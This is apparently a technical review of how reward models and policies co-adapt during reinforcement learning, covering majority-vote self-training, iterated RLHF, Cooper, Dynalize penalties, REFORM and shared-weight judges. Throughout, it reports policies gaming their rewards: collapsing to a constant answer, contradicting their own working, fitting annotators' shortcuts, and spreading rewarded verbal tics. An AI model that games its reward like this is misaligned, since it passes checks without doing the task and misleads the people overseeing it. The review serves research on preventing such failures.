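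Training raises a learned reward in the places its own policy visits and lowers it in the places the other policies visit. Suppose the other policies have found the corners and one policy hasn't. Training then lowers that policy's reward at the corners and never raises it. Once the reward is close to zero everywhere, nothing draws the policy towards a corner, and the reward there doesn't recover unless the policy visits.

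Grimm and Singh show three runs with different outcomes. In one, a single learned reward covered all four corners and the other three rewards covered none. In another, one reward covered three corners and a second covered the fourth. Only the last run divided the corners among the rewards as intended. Grimm and Singh chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common the failure is.

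Their remedy gives the most weight to whichever reward is closest to vanishing. If $U_i$ is the total that policy $i$ expects to collect of its own reward, the weight on that term is

$$\alpha_i = 10 \cdot \frac{e^{-2U_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2U_j}}.$$

If three policies are each expected to collect a reward of 2 and the fourth is expected to collect 0, the fourth gets a weight of about 9.5 and the others about 0.17 each. Training then concentrates on giving the fourth policy reward it can collect. Grimm and Singh found that this weighting made the problem much less common and was the most stable of those they tried.

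### Successes that count as failures

A loop can also break down because the policy has become good. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem with AGILE, a method for teaching a policy to follow instructions in a grid world. An instruction might specify a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model takes the instruction and the current arrangement of blocks, and estimates the probability $D$ that the arrangement fulfils the instruction. The policy receives a reward of 1 when $D$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

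The reward model's positive examples come from a fixed collection of correctly finished arrangements, and its negative examples are whatever the policy has produced. This works at first, when the policy gets almost everything wrong. But as the policy improves, more of its arrangements are correct, and the reward model still trains on them as negatives.

Suppose each training batch is half positive and half negative, and a share $s$ of the policy's arrangements are correct and look just like those in the collection. A perfectly fitted reward model then gives a correct arrangement the score

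$$D = \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

$D$'s output for correct work is 1 when the policy never succeeds and 0.67 when it succeeds half the time. When the policy nearly always succeeds, the output is barely above 0.5, so a small error is enough to remove the reward for correct work, and the policy then gets worse. Ho and Ermon's discriminator also ends at 0.5 when imitation succeeds, but AGILE's reward threshold is exactly 0.5, so its reward can switch between 1 and 0.

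AGILE deals with this by ranking the negatives by $D$ and training the reward model only on the share $\rho$ with the lowest scores, since those with the highest scores are the most likely to be successes. For example, a batch of ten arrangements from the policy might contain six correct ones, with scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.62, and four wrong ones, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The wrong one at 0.70 is a near miss, with the circle two cells above the square instead of directly above it.

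| Share kept ($\rho$) | Negatives kept | Correct arrangements among them | Near miss among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | No |
| 30% | 3 | 0 | No |

Keeping fewer negatives removes mislabeled examples, but it also removes near misses, which are the best examples for teaching the reward model what "directly above" means. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore advise tuning $\rho$ for each task. The method also depends on the reward model already ranking most successes above most failures, since otherwise the method discards the wrong examples.

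On a task with 990 possible instructions, the policy did best with $\rho = 25\%$, succeeding in 99.5% of episodes. With larger values of $\rho$, it learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps, and the reward model's accuracy also fell. The policy reached only 60% success when the fixed collection had 8,000 examples of finished arrangements, and the best results required more than 100,000.

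Early in training, AGILE's reward model often rewarded wrong arrangements, with a false positive rate between 20% and 50%, but the policy still learned faster than one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. The true reward itself was not the problem, since a policy trained on it with an extra training task reached 99.9%. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that a lenient reward helps the policy start learning, then becomes stricter as the reward model improves. This result suggests that an immature reward model doesn't always hold the policy back. Early in training, errors that are too generous may do less harm than the logarithmic reward's errors, which are too low on average.

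### A language model that votes on its own answers

Unlike AGILE, whose reward model always has outside examples of correct work, some methods for language models use none. The most common one uses majority voting. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Each solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The policy's own answers thus replace a separate reward model.

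This can work because the most common answer among many attempts is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. Among 32 solutions, the correct answer will almost always be the most common. Training the model towards the most common answer can then raise its success rate on that problem from 40% towards 100%, without anyone supplying the correct answer.

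Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They measured accuracy on three other competition sets. At its peak, training with voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy, whichever training set they used. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched the accuracy from training on the true answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of that level.

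Models that don't specialise in mathematics can benefit too. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on MATH problems. Its accuracy on a standard test of 500 such problems rose from 39.2% to 46.8% with voting and to 47.0% with true answers, so voting gave almost the full benefit of having the answers.

It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from the votes. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite earlier experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as true ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had. In that case, the method would still be useful, but the gains would stop once the model was using those abilities fully.

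### From agreement to nonsense

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with some unrelated words. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse. On MATH, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

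Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's final answer contradicts its own working. The problem asks for the sum $m+n$ of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A model trained on majority votes correctly simplified the fraction to 109/33 and wrote that the sum was 109 + 33 = 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward checks only the final answer, and 0 is an answer that the model's samples can easily agree on.

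Part of the explanation is in how these methods turn rewards into updates. Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm that compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If solution $i$ earns $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If six out of eight solutions agree, each of those six has an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other two about −1.73. The two lose probability even if they are right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves what this leads to for a single problem: the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

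When all eight solutions to a problem agree, they all earn the maximum reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens both to a model that solves every problem and to one that always answers 1. Shafayat and colleagues argue that a model will become the second kind when that is easier than learning to solve the problems. Bounding the reward, which helped against noise, would not help here because the reward from voting is already either 0 or 1.

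Small sets of problems can be safe for the same reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the 30 unlabelled problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave the same answer to each problem nearly every time, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model settled on an answer to each problem, often a good one, and then had nothing left to learn. On a large dataset, new problems keep pushing the model to give consistent answers, until the simplest way to do so is to give the same answer to every problem.

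Other rewards based on the model's own confidence fail in similar ways. One rewards low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, models trained on this reward ended up repeating the same few words until they reached the length limit. Rahman and colleagues found that *self-certainty*, which also rewards confident predictions, led to collapse in every setting they tried.

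### Labels that hold still

Wrong labels alone do not explain the collapse. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Those labels were fixed, however, while a majority vote changes with the model. If the model starts to answer 1 more often, the vote soon turns to 1 as well. (The experiment also kept 30% of the true answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the labels.)

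Shafayat and colleagues also tested fixed labels made without any true answers. They saved the original model's majority votes and used them as labels throughout training. Training stayed stable, and the model did about as well as one trained on fresh votes. This suggests that constantly updating the labels added little benefit on that task and made training less stable.

The obvious cost is that saved labels can't improve. Zhang and colleagues try to get around this with a *teacher*, a second copy of the model that changes slowly. The teacher's votes provide the labels, and after each step its weights become

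$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot \text{teacher} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{policy}.$$

During training, $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, the old weights' share of the teacher halves in about 70 steps. At 0.9999 this takes about 7,000 steps, so the teacher hardly changes late in training. If the policy starts answering 1 to everything, the teacher will take a long time to do the same, and the policy loses reward in the meantime.

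Zhang and colleagues also tried using another language model to reword each problem, then taking the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. Rewording doesn't expose a model that answers 0 to everything, because it also answers 0 to the reworded problem. The slow teacher stayed stable on both datasets.

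The following results are for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on that version of DAPO. GSM8K consists of fairly easy word problems, and AMC and AIME consist of competition problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.8% | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 87.2% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |
| Majority vote | 91.7% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Self-certainty | 77.6% | 82.0% | 49.9% | 15.0% |
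| Low entropy | 80.8% | 79.4% | 45.5% | 15.0% |
| Vote on the rewritten problem | 88.0% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Vote of the slow teacher | 94.0% | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |

Training with the slow teacher reached 94.0% on GSM8K, more than training on the true answers did, and Zhang and colleagues present this as one of their main results. However, the original model scored only 27.8% on GSM8K but 72.4% on the harder MATH problems, so it probably knew how to solve many of the GSM8K problems and failed for another reason, such as the format of its answers. Training on the true answers was clearly better on the other three tests, and its relative advantage was largest on AIME, the hardest of them.

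The teacher does need some updating. When Zhang and colleagues never updated it, its labels stayed about equally accurate, and the final score on GSM8K was 88.4% instead of 94.0%. The differences on the other tests were smaller, from 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. This result conflicts somewhat with that of Shafayat and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from fresh labels, but they compared saved labels with votes that changed at every step, not with a slowly updated teacher. A slowly updated teacher is still an earlier version of the policy and likely shares many of its mistakes.

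### Easier problems and a better starting point

The choice of problems also affects how soon a model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes through it. The model did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. They could pick these problems without knowing any answers, by choosing those on which the original model's solutions agreed most. The reward rose quickly to around 0.9, which left the model with little more to gain from agreement. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why it didn't collapse, but note that it still might with longer training.

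Some models do not benefit from voting. With 1,024 training problems, Rahman and colleagues found that only a model specialised in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, gained for a while on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged towards a single output. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve at all, although the same model gained 7.6 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

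The training problems may explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues removed every problem that a model solved in all 16 attempts or in none, which excluded the easiest problems. Zhang and colleagues used the whole MATH training set, and when they trained Llama on the harder DAPO problems instead, its gain fell from 7.6 points to 3.6. Shafayat and colleagues also found that voting failed sooner on harder problems.

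Rahman and colleagues also found that Llama's written reasoning often did not support its answers to mathematics problems, even when those answers were correct. They suspected that such a model memorises answers during reinforcement learning instead of learning to reason, and that better preparation might help. So they trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full worked reasoning. For comparison, they trained another model on the same problems with only the final solutions.

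After this preparation, majority voting worked for the model trained on the reasoning, though the gains were modest. They were much larger when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, but this extra text did not help without the worked reasoning. Every worked example had a verified final answer, so the model got outside information about correct answers before reinforcement learning. The Atari policies of Ibarz and colleagues similarly got outside information beforehand, from demonstrations.

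### How much outside information a loop needs

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and an evaluator can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside grounding. Their main example is URPO, which combines policy training and reward modelling in a single step. In URPO, the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and Wang and colleagues conclude that human preference data is "a strict prerequisite".

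That conclusion is too strong for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' slow teacher used no true answers during training and did not collapse. But mathematical answers are easy to compare, and a capable model's correct answers tend to agree while its errors vary. The conclusion is more convincing for tasks such as writing essays. Two good essays on the same subject will not match word for word, so an evaluator can't count matching answers and has to learn what makes an essay good.

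Even a little outside information can help a lot. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used them only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping there kept most of the gains. Stopping early doesn't change the reward, and a model that trains further will still collapse.

The survey also recommends making the evaluator compete with the policy. In APO, for example, the two train in alternation, and the evaluator adapts to the policy's latest outputs without new human annotations at every step. Competition forces the evaluator to respond to whatever the policy has learned to exploit, but the evaluator still needs a fixed standard of success. That standard comes from the expert's recordings in adversarial imitation and from the collection of finished arrangements in AGILE.

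## Choosing when to update the reward model and on what data

Developers who have an outside source of judgement, such as annotators or a program that checks answers, still have to decide when to use it and on which behaviour. They have four main options, and can combine the last with any of the others.

| Option | What the reward model trains on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the reward | Behaviour from before the policy's training | Scores become unreliable as the policy changes |
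| Refresh it | The policy's latest behaviour | New labels every round, and a risk of forgetting |
| Refit it on everything | All the behaviour labelled so far | New labels every round, and longer training each time |
| Add outside data | Behaviour that the policy did not produce | An expert, a simulator or a second model to produce it |

If every round adds the same amount of data, four rounds of refreshing train the reward model on four batches, while four rounds of refitting train it on 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). Human labeling can still cost more than computing. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a whole run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

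### Labels at the start or throughout

Christiano and colleagues tested a fixed reward by collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes led to a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same long rallies kept repeating. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. It may have failed to learn the value of scoring because an untrained policy loses points constantly and rarely wins one.

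Their normal schedule collected labels throughout training, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, so the period from one to two million steps brought as many labels as the period from two to four million. This schedule gives the reward model a good start and still lets it adapt when the policy reaches new situations.

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline labelling for language models, using equal numbers of labels. When both policies were trained with 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 71%.) Online training made no real difference on the style tasks, where the online policy, trained with 5,000 labels, won 50% of the comparisons for cheerful text and 52% for vivid description. A reward model probably needs few examples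 to recognise a cheerful tone, and those tasks also held the policy at a small, fixed KL divergence from the original model.

In the online runs, the number of labels due before training episode $n$ was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the number of labels before training starts, $N$ the final number, and $N_\pi$ the total of two million episodes. Halfway through training, the annotators had supplied three quarters of the labels still to come after the start. The 19 refits were evenly spaced by number of labels, so most of them also fell in the first half. Each refit started afresh and went once through all the labels so far. If the reward model had kept its old weights instead, it would have seen the earliest labels 20 times by the end, with a greater risk of overfitting to them.

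The summarisation result is weaker evidence for online labels than it looks. The same pool of annotators supplied the training labels and judged the final summaries, and they seem to have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The online policy copied 71% of its sentences whole for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Some of its lead over the offline policy may therefore come from fitting the annotators' shortcut more closely. Ziegler and colleagues also caution that training runs vary a lot and that they could not afford to repeat them with human labels.

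When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels online, the reward model had sometimes already trained on a careless annotator's answers by the time the labelling company identified that person. The system was also hard to debug, since an error in labelling, reward training or policy training stopped all three. They concluded that it would work better to label a batch, train the reward model on it, freeze the reward model while the policy trains, and then label a new batch from the new policy.

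### Repeated rounds

Many developers of language models now work in such rounds. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the first reward model is trained mostly on mediocre answers and so is unreliable at the high end of its scale, where the trained policy's answers fall. New rounds correct this, but they are expensive and slow.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that pooling the data from all rounds worked best, and also measured how much each round of 1,000 comparisons adds. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the annotators, and the gap between its scores and the learned reward shrank from round to round. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design tested.

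The rounds helped much less if the policy carried its earlier training forward. Restarting from the supervised model each time was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become too uniform for further training to change them much. A compromise starts each round from a point between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights:

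$$\text{start}_k = (1-\eta)\,\text{start}_{k-1} + \eta\,\text{final}_{k-1}.$$

This improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting, and it could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already exploited the old one. Restarting avoids the problem but discards the policy's training each time.

### An update at every step

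*Cooper* updates the reward model after every step of policy training, on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. A simple program, Math-Verify, can also compare a solution with the reference answer, but it often fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Of the 360 solutions it accepted on a test set, 345 were correct, but it missed another 204 correct ones.

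The updates take advantage of the fact that Math-Verify is usually right when it accepts a solution:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the current reward model scores them for the policy's own update.
2. The system picks one solution that Math-Verify accepts as the good example.
3. A copy of the starting policy rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify does not reject the result, the copy tries again.
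4. The reward model trains to score the good example above the rewritten one. If no valid pair turns up, it skips the problem.

Math-Verify's rejections are weaker evidence than its acceptances, since 28% of the solutions it rejected on the test set were correct. The deliberate rewriting reduces this problem because the copy has instructions to get the answer wrong.

*Cooper* compared updating the reward model jointly with the policy to holding the same reward model fixed. With the fixed reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 58% on MATH500 and then fell below 52% after about step 120, while its reward rose to nearly 1.0. With joint updating, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The paper is inconsistent about how far the fixed run fell, since its results table lists only 29.7%. Both figures are below the 54.6% the policy scored before this training.

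Using Math-Verify alone as the reward gave 57.55%, half a percentage point less than joint updating. Developers could therefore have avoided the severe failure that joint updating prevented by simply dropping the learned reward. Joint updating is likely to be more useful where a program can confirm some good answers but misses many others.

It is less clear why the updates work. The policy's exploits never appear as bad examples, because every bad example is a rewritten good one. The updates may help by tying the score more closely to the final answer in solutions written in the policy's current style. The reward model's test set accuracy stayed around 89.7% during joint training, barely above the 89.4% of the fixed version, which the policy exploited badly.

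### Treating newer answers as better

Where no program can check the answers, Shi and colleagues get labels for the reward model from the policy's own progress. Their method, Mutual-Taught, assumes that the policy's answers after an update are better than its answers before. It divides about 60,000 prompts into three parts:

1. On the first part, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers.
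2. On the second part, the old and new policies both answer each prompt, and the reward model trains to prefer the new policy's answer.
3. On the third part, the policy trains again, using the updated reward model's rankings.

The starting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The win rate rose to 38.4% after the first policy update and 54.1% after the second. A version with a fixed reward model used all three parts for policy training and reached 47.2%, so updating the reward model helped more than a third policy update.

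The method works only if the policy has really improved. If the reward model overrates flattery and the first update makes the policy more flattering, the second step labels the flattering answers as better, and the error grows. Shi and colleagues filter out pairs in which the new answer scores more than one standard deviation below the old one. They also pick the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and stop if its win rate is under 60%. But both the scores and the win rates come from the old reward model, so neither can catch an exploit that it scores highly. Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the two models settle on shared blind spots.

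Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation may set in if the updates continue indefinitely. GPT-4's judgements suggest that it did not occur in the experiments, which covered at most two rounds.

### Penalties written during training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its output. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method named Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, marked by whether training is reinforcing or discouraging them. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty, such as a penalty for packing several questions into one sentence. A smaller model then checks every answer against the active penalties, and the policy's reward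 becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer breaks penalty $j$ and 0 otherwise. When a penalty no longer applies to any of the sampled answers, the system drops it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks:

| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best score | Final score |
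|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty targeted it, and then declined. A single "Okay" does no harm, so an annotator who sees only one reply has little reason to mark it down. The habit is visible only across many replies, which the large model is given as input.

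The large model that picked out these habits, GLM 5.2, was also the MindEval judge, so its scores could favour policies trained to avoid them. But final scores from a different judge, Kimi-K3, showed a similar gap (4.06 with penalties, 3.54 without).

Baldo and colleagues also tried training the reward model on what they had found. They made about 15,000 pairs in which the better answer incurred no penalty and the worse one incurred at least one, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. In a new run with this reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the policy's new habits were mostly different from the old ones.

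This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to repair a reward model once and then freeze it. It does not show that repeated retraining would fail, since Baldo and colleagues retrained only once. Their choice of pairs may also have limited the repair. Each better answer had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data could reinforce any other errors that model had.

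Dynalize needs an extra check on every answer, and it can act only after a habit has appeared. It can also forget, like a discriminator that loses what it learned earlier. Some habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system then dropped their penalties. Nothing would stop a new policy trained on the frozen final reward from picking up those habits.

### Data from outside the loop

All these methods can label only behaviour that the policy has already produced. Data from another source can cover behaviour that the policy has not tried or no longer shows. Demonstrations are the most familiar kind, and Ibarz and colleagues relied on them in Atari games that are hard to explore. But demonstrations are not always available. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

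Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate the missing behaviour with a simulator. They first let a random policy explore, and train a model of how the environment responds to actions. They then search for imaginary trajectories $\tau$ that would be useful to label:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

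Here $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the trajectory is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on plausibility. The usefulness $J$ takes four forms in turn. The first favours trajectories on which several reward models disagree, and the second favours those unlike the ones already labelled. The third favours the highest predicted reward, to expose exploits before any policy finds them, and the fourth favours the lowest, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model trains on these labels. It starts from a few labelled demonstrations, which can be poor because the labels mark which parts are good.

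In one experiment by Reddy and colleagues, a policy had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During reward learning it started in the lower left corner, so it rarely came near the trap. The start was then moved to the upper right corner. A reward model trained on the policy's own behaviour had not learned about the trap, and it rewarded moving past the goal towards the upper right. From the new start, policies using it never succeeded and got caught in the trap 75% of the time. The reward model trained on imaginary trajectories identified every unsafe state, and its policy always avoided the trap.

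Reddy and colleagues designed the trap task to favour their method. Their method still did better in a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, because the policy's own driving was too uniform and rarely left the road. The best results in that game came from trajectories that were plausible under the learned model, whereas the trap task needed trajectories without this restriction. All the users were simulated, and a person might struggle to label an image of an impossible situation.

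*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a language model's reward model to find the reward model's own failures. REFORM takes a policy that reliably writes good answers and steers it, word by word, towards those that the reward model scores lowest. At each step it chooses only among the policy's most likely next words, so the answer should stay good while its score drops. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers, and REFORM steers those answers towards high scores. If a good answer ends up scoring below the original bad one, or a bad answer above the original good one, REFORM adds the pair to the training data with the correct label.

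This added about 4,250 pairs to a dataset of 42,537 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. Pathmanathan and Huang then padded, misspelled, repeated or capitalised parts of the test answers. These changes reduced the retrained reward model's accuracy less on average than the original's, though the retrained model did slightly worse with capitals. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and on a second dataset from 68.8% to 67.0%. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

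Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the method makes a reward model robust in general, and the experience of Baldo and colleagues is a reason for caution. Training stopped early in REFORM's reinforcement learning test, so a longer run might have found new exploits. The labels are also reliable only if the first policy still writes good answers when the method pushes it towards low scores.

### When fresh data narrow the reward model

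These results seem to conflict with those of McKinney and colleagues. Fresh data protected the current policy in Pong and in repeated rounds on language models. But in HalfCheetah, data from a policy that improved quickly left the reward model with too few examples of the stages between bad and good behaviour.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows both effects. They trained the reward model on comparisons between the new and old policies, on older pairs labelled by the original reward model, or on a mixture. With only the new comparisons, the reward model got slightly worse. With only the older pairs, it did not get worse, but the policy trained with it lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder technical questions. The mixture gave the best results overall. So fresh data are needed to guide the current policy, and the narrowing comes from including too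 little older data alongside them.

Keeping all the old data helps less the longer the loop runs. The first round, which comes from the starting policy, supplies a quarter of the comparisons after four equal rounds, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, but only 2% after 50, as in HalfCheetah. The success of pooling over four rounds is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a much longer loop. One remedy is to include contrasting behavior in every round, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did by comparing the current policy with a fixed reference policy.

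A reward model updated on one policy's behaviour can still be useful for training others. Shi and colleagues used their updated reward model to train Mistral-7B, a different language model, and its AlpacaEval win rate reached 46.8%, compared with 42.0% using the original reward model. But Mistral-7B could already follow instructions, so it probably gave few of the bad answers that expose a narrow reward. After one update, the reward model's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.8% on reasoning but fell from 87.8% to 85.1% on safety, and its safety accuracy recovered only after the second update.

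If the developer wants to keep only the policy and still has a source of labels, the best-supported choice is to update the reward model frequently on all the data so far. A mostly reliable checker like Math-Verify can supply the labels cheaply. Penalties suit open-ended tasks where retraining the reward model would be too slow.

A reward model meant for new policies needs training data that covers a wider range of behaviour, including clumsy and unsafe behaviour that the current policy no longer shows. Training only on the latest data is therefore a poor choice, and imaginary trajectories or comparisons with weak policies are worth the extra effort. Developers who can't get new labels are left with a fixed reward model. They can look for its failures beforehand, as REFORM does, but they should also keep the policy's training short, because the fixed rewards in *Cooper* and in the experiments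 of Baldo and colleagues worked at first and failed later in the run.

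## Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model

Training a reward model alongside the policy usually means keeping two large networks in memory. Several recent methods for language models use a single network for both. But every update to the policy then also changes the reward model's weights, so its scores can shift even if its training data stay the same.

### Three arrangements of the weights

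In the simplest arrangement, the policy and the reward model are separate networks that share only data. Ibarz and colleagues used this arrangement in their Atari experiments, where one network scored screen images and another chose the moves.

The two networks can also be separate but start from the same pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues started both from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and gave the reward model a new final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. They may share errors from pretraining, but training one network does not change the other's weights. *RL Tango* (2025) also starts two separate networks from the same pretrained model, a generator that solves problems and a verifier that checks the solutions step by step.

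In the third arrangement, one network serves as both the policy and the reward model. It may have two final layers, called heads, on top of shared layers. Newer methods often omit the second head. The model writes an answer to one prompt, then judges that answer in response to another.

Many developers freeze the pretrained model and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. If the policy and the reward model have separate adapters on the same frozen base, they share no trainable weights, so for co-adaptation they count as separate networks. If they share one adapter, they count as one network.

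To see what sharing changes, let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If a policy update changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the score of that same answer changes by roughly

$$s_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x,y) - s_\theta(x,y) \approx \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y) \cdot \Delta\theta,$$

where $\nabla_\theta s_\theta$ is the sensitivity of the score to each weight. With separate networks, the policy update doesn't touch the reward model's weights, so the change is exactly zero. With shared weights it generally isn't, and further training as a judge has to correct any damage.

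Freezing part of the reward model does not prevent co-adaptation if the policy shares the rest. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) deals with image generators that check their own output. One part of the verifier stays frozen, but the verifier also uses layers it shares with the generator, and training updates an adapter on those layers.

### The case for one network

The most obvious advantage is cost. There is no second model to store, and a judge with shared layers can reuse computation that the policy has already done. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, estimate that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model takes about twice the GPU capacity of their single-network method. (Part of the saving comes from scoring the policy's answers with a simple rule, which needs no reward model at all.)

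Supporters also want a judge that improves with the policy. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a "competence mismatch" between an improving policy and a fixed judge. They also object that preference data normally train only the judge and instruction data only the policy, although each kind of data could help train the other. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) argues that writing a report and evaluating one draw on overlapping abilities, such as understanding the question and weighing the evidence. Training the evaluator should therefore also improve the abilities the writer uses.

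DeepSeek uses a shared network in its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks where answers can't be checked simply, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which judges answers using written rubrics and is trained by reinforcement learning in both roles. DeepSeek credits this with robust scoring from only a few human annotations. DeepSeek's use of the design shows that it is workable at a very large scale, but not that it works better than a separate reward model.

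Sharing weights might also make the reward model harder to exploit. Ziegler and colleagues hoped that joint training would keep the reward model strong enough to withstand the policy. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) turns a similar idea into a theorem. In its setup, an actor that writes plans shares most of its network with a judge and an editor. The theorem assumes that any change to the shared layers affects the judge or the editor, so the actor's own small head is the only part it can change without affecting either of them.

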